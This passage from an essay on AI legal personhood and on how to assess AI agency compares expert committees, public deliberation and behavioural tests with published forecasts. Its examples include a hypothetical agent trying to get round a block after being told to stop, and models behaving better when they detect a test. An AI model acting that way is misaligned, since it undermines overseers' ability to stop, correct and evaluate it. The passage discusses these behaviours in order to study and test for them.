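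For now, the reply is stronger. The argument about ownerless agents does not depend on agency, since people can sue a ship even though it has no goals. Letting courts seize an agent's assets would solve much of the problem without general personhood. The argument about incentives does depend on agency, and the evidence for it is weak. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not work harder for outcomes they preferred, so it is unclear whether a fine would influence them. Mythos 5 usually obeyed an explicit prohibition, which suggests that clear instructions may work better than penalties on current systems.

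This could change if future systems keep the same goals for months and reliably drop a harmful plan when carrying it out would lose them resources. Researchers could test for both before any legislature grants a legal status. *Beyond Tools and Persons* describes proposals short of personhood that would give capable agents legal duties but no rights. In practice, a person would still have to enforce those duties, perhaps by designing the agent to follow them or shutting it down when it did not. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose personhood for AI altogether, and their recommendations include that natural persons keep control.

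### Who should decide what a system is like?

According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, many of the personhood bills share almost identical wording, and experts on AI or consciousness contributed little to them. AI Frontiers suggests that federal or state committees study the issue and that governments test narrow kinds of legal status on a small scale.

A committee of experts could examine evidence that most people can't interpret, such as a model's training data or internal activity. It could also state which account of agency it was using, so readers would know whether its members disagreed about the system or only about what "agency" means.

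An expert committee's conclusions could depend heavily on its members, since safety researchers and industry specialists were far apart in Field's survey. Some experts also have money at stake. Employees and shareholders of AI developers may gain from a reassuring report, and researchers whose funding depends on concern about AI may gain from an alarming one. Excluding everyone with such ties would probably remove many of the people who know the most capable models best. A committee could instead include people with opposing interests and publish its members' financial interests and any dissenting opinions.

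Another option is public deliberation, in which a group of ordinary people hears evidence, questions experts and discusses the issue before making recommendations. This is a good way to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should pay for precautions, because the public bears many of the losses and technical training doesn't give anyone special authority over these choices.

Its conclusions about what AI systems are like may be unreliable, because the choice of materials and speakers could influence them. A short video or an expert's endorsement can change how much of a mind people see in AI. Organisers could give separate groups different wordings and speakers, and check whether they reach the same conclusions. An expert committee should take the same precaution, because wording also changed AI researchers' forecasts in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues.

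Behavioural tests with published predictions offer a more direct check. Suppose an engineer predicts a 5% chance that an AI agent will try to get round a block after someone tells it to stop, and a safety tester predicts 40%. If the agent does so in 35 of 100 trials, the engineer's average Brier score is about 0.32 and the tester's is 0.23, where lower is better. These numbers are also invented, but anyone could check a real result without knowing who employs the forecasters or what they mean by "goal".

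Such tests have limits too. A model that has no failures in 100 independent trials could still fail up to about 3% of the time (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would be unacceptable if one failure could shut down a hospital. A model may also behave better when it detects signs of a test, and results can become outdated when a developer updates the model.

Even so, tests are the best of these methods for estimating the probability in the cost calculation, and public deliberation is better for deciding how to value the losses. Experts are most useful for designing the tests and judging whether they resemble the situations in which people will use the system. A developer could still bias the tests by picking tasks that its model handles well, and a critic could do so by picking tasks designed to make it fail. A regulator could let each side write half of the tasks and require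 both to publish their predictions for all of them.
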